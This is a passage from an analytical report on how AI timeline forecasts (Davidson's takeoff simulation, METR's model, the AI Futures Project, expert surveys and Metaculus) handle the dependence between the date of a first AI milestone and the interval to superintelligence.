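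Some of the dependence came from discarding draws. If a combination of inputs implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research, the simulation redrew everything except the computation needed for AGI. This ruled out a large gap when AGI was easy to build, because the 20% milestone would already have passed. Rejecting combinations in this way makes two inputs dependent even if they start out independent. The redrawing lowered the median gap from a factor of 10,000 to about 2,000.

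The results appeared in a table of dates, a table of takeoff lengths and a chart of the runs. The chart is easy to misread because its horizontal axis shows the year of full automation, which is the later milestone. A longer interval makes that date later by definition, so the two would be positively correlated even if the interval were unrelated to the date of the earlier milestone. With standard deviations of ten years for the earlier date and three for an independent interval, the correlation between the interval and the later date would be 0.29. A conversion needs to account for how the interval depends on the earlier date. To see that, a reader would have to subtract each run's interval from its date of full automation to get the earlier date, then plot the interval against it.

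*An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, by the research institute Epoch AI, describes the website that accompanied the report. Epoch AI also wrote the code and ran the 10,000 simulations. Visitors to the site can enter their own inputs and see the resulting path. If they assume AGI is harder to build, they can see the date and the interval change together.

A results page called *Monte Carlo analysis*, with the inputs that Davidson chose, gives percentiles for both dates and for the interval.

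| | 10th percentile | 20th | Median | 80th | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could automate 20% of tasks | 2027.7 | 2030.0 | 2038.3 | 2058.8 | 2046.5 |
| AI could automate 100% of tasks | 2029.6 | 2032.7 | 2043.3 | 2070.3 | 2051.5 |
| Interval in years | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 5.1 |

The averages add up to within a tenth of a year, but the medians are off by two years. Part of that discrepancy arises because the takeoff lengths cover only the 89% of runs that reach full automation by 2100, while the date percentiles cover all runs.

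A reader can test the dependence between date and interval from the three distributions, without seeing the runs. The simulation gives a 10% chance of full automation by 2029.6. Convolving the first and third rows as if they were independent gives only about 6%, while pairing the earliest dates with the shortest intervals gives about 14%. The simulation's 10% is about halfway between, so the dependence in its early runs is clearly positive but far from perfect. These calculations require some interpolation between percentiles, and the mismatch in conditions makes the 6% slightly too high, if anything.

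Davidson also ran the simulation with a lower median for the computation needed to train AGI, 10^31 operations instead of 10^36. The median date of full automation moved from 2043 to 2034, and the median takeoff shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7. Takeoff therefore lengthened by about a month and a half for each year of delay, close to the two months in Kwa's test of the AI Futures Model.

He then adjusted the takeoff lengths by eye. He added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff under one year, to allow for a sudden jump in ability, and made takeoffs about 30% longer in general, to allow for practical delays. The published result lists percentiles for the interval without dates, so it loses the link between the two, as Lifland's and Kokotajlo's adjustments did.

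Davidson gave only a best guess, less than a year, for the time from AGI to superintelligence, which is the part of most interest for a conversion. He named one case in which early AGI could lead to a slower finish. If training AGI takes very little computation, under 10^28 operations, there may not be enough computers to run the copies needed to speed up research much. The dependence would then be negative at the very early end, where his simulation of the preceding stage has positive dependence.

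The 2023 dates are now too late. The AI Futures Project noted that computing power and algorithms had improved faster than the model assumed, and that updated inputs give medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The old takeoff lengths are probably too long to combine with a new date, because the inputs that made the date earlier would also have shortened many of the takeoffs.

### Independent inputs in METR's model

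Thomas Kwa designed the simpler model that METR published in February 2026 partly because he found the AI Futures Model hard to understand and too sensitive to how quickly doublings in task length get easier. Changing that setting could move its AC forecast from 2028 to 2049. Kwa's model has eight parameters and draws each independently from its own range. Its median forecast for when AI will automate 99% of AI research is 2032. It does not forecast later milestones.

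A model's dates and intervals can depend on each other even when its inputs are independent. One of the eight parameters sets how much effective compute must grow for AI to go from automating 50% of research tasks to 73%. Kwa's range for this growth is about 4.5-fold to about 67-fold. His other starting assumptions are that algorithms improve fivefold a year and computing power grows 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows about thirteenfold a year.

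Suppose AI could automate 25% of research tasks in January 2026 and the growth rate stays constant. The table shows the two ends of the range.

| Growth needed to go from 50% to 73% | Time to reach 50% | Time from 50% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold | 8 months | 2.7 years |
| 67-fold | 22 months | 7.5 years |

The slower case reaches 50% automation 14 months later and then takes almost five years longer to get from there to 99%. A single parameter, drawn independently of the others, therefore makes a date and the interval after it positively dependent. In the full model, the dates differ because automation speeds up research and the growth of computing power slows after 2029, but the same parameter still delays both milestones.

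The same reasoning applies to the interval that the model leaves out. The other parameter with a large effect on the model's dates is how quickly software improvements get harder to find. If they get harder quickly, automation comes late and the takeoff after it should be slower too. Adding Lifland's interval to METR's date as if the two were independent ignores this link. Kwa provides the formulas, the ranges and a computational notebook, so a reader could restore the link by rerunning the model, sorting the runs by that parameter, and giving longer intervals to the runs where difficulty grows fastest.

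Kwa's median also depends on deliberately cautious assumptions, such as AI never quite automating all research, while the AI Futures Model assumes that AI eventually does every coding task. Apart from any question of correlation, an interval from one model doesn't start at exactly the milestone where the other ends.

### Separate questions

Surveys and forecasting platforms usually ask about the date and the interval in separate questions. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of AI experts conducted in 2012 and 2013. Assuming that science would continue without major disruption, respondents gave the years by which they thought "high-level machine intelligence" would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The term meant AI able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents then gave the chance that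 superintelligence would follow within two years and within thirty years.

The median answers for the date were 2022, 2040 and 2075. For the interval, they were a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. A lognormal curve through those two points has a median of about 12 years and a 90th percentile of about 70 years, though the 90th percentile depends heavily on the choice of curve.

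The chance of superintelligence by 2070 is at least 25%, however the date of machine intelligence and the interval to superintelligence depend on each other. This is the smallest possible overlap between a 50% chance of machine intelligence by 2040 and a 75% chance that the interval is at most thirty years. The chance of superintelligence by 2070 is at most 90%, which is the chance of machine intelligence by 2075. If the date and the interval are not negatively dependent, the lower limit rises to 37.5%.

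The range from 37.5% to 90% is too wide to be much use. Each respondent answered both questions, but the medians can't show whether people who expected early dates also expected short intervals.

On Metaculus, different people answered the two questions. The October 2025 figures give quite different results under different assumptions:

- If early dates go with short waits throughout, the middle half of the forecast for superintelligence runs from early 2027 to August 2042, with a median of June 2030.
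- If the date and the wait are independent, the median is around 2033, using two lognormals joined at the median for each quantity.
- Whatever the dependence, the median must fall between September 2027 and August 2042.

The sum of the medians, June 2030, is correct only if the first milestone's date and the interval are completely positively dependent, which is doubtful when that milestone is so loosely defined.

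The 2023 survey of AI academics produced two medians, 2047 and 2116, which the AI Futures Project cites as answers for two definitions of AGI. Much of the 69-year gap probably reflects how respondents understood the questions, so it would be a mistake to treat it as an interval and add it to anyone's date. The survey also doesn't directly cover superintelligence.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave no interval, so anyone converting its forecast has to get both the interval and the dependence between date and interval from elsewhere.

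The table lists how each forecast treats the link and what its readers can use.

| Source | When | Treatment of the link | What is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, model | December 2025, revised August 2026 | Both dates come from one run, with some correlated settings | Interactive model and charts |
| Lifland's own forecast | December 2025 | Date and interval adjusted separately | Three percentiles for AC, two probabilities for the interval |
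| Kokotajlo's own forecast | December 2025 | Date and interval adjusted separately, with doubts about the model's link | Charts, one of them drawn by eye |
| Lifland and Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Link not stated | Charts of arrival dates for AC, TED-AI and superintelligence |
| Halstead | August 2026 | Changes the takeoffs in each run, then reweights the runs by AC date | The steps in words and a chart of TED-AI dates |
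| Davidson, simulation | 2023 | Both dates come from one run, with correlated inputs | Percentiles, a chart of the runs and Epoch AI's interactive model |
| Davidson, own forecast | 2023 | Interval adjusted alone | Percentiles for the interval up to AGI |
| METR | February 2026 | Independent inputs, no interval to superintelligence | Formulas, ranges and a notebook |
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–2013 | Separate questions to the same people | Median answers to each question |
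| Metaculus | October 2025 | Separate questions to different people | Median and middle half for each question |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 2026 | No question about the interval | Date of AGI and the chance that it never comes before 2100 |
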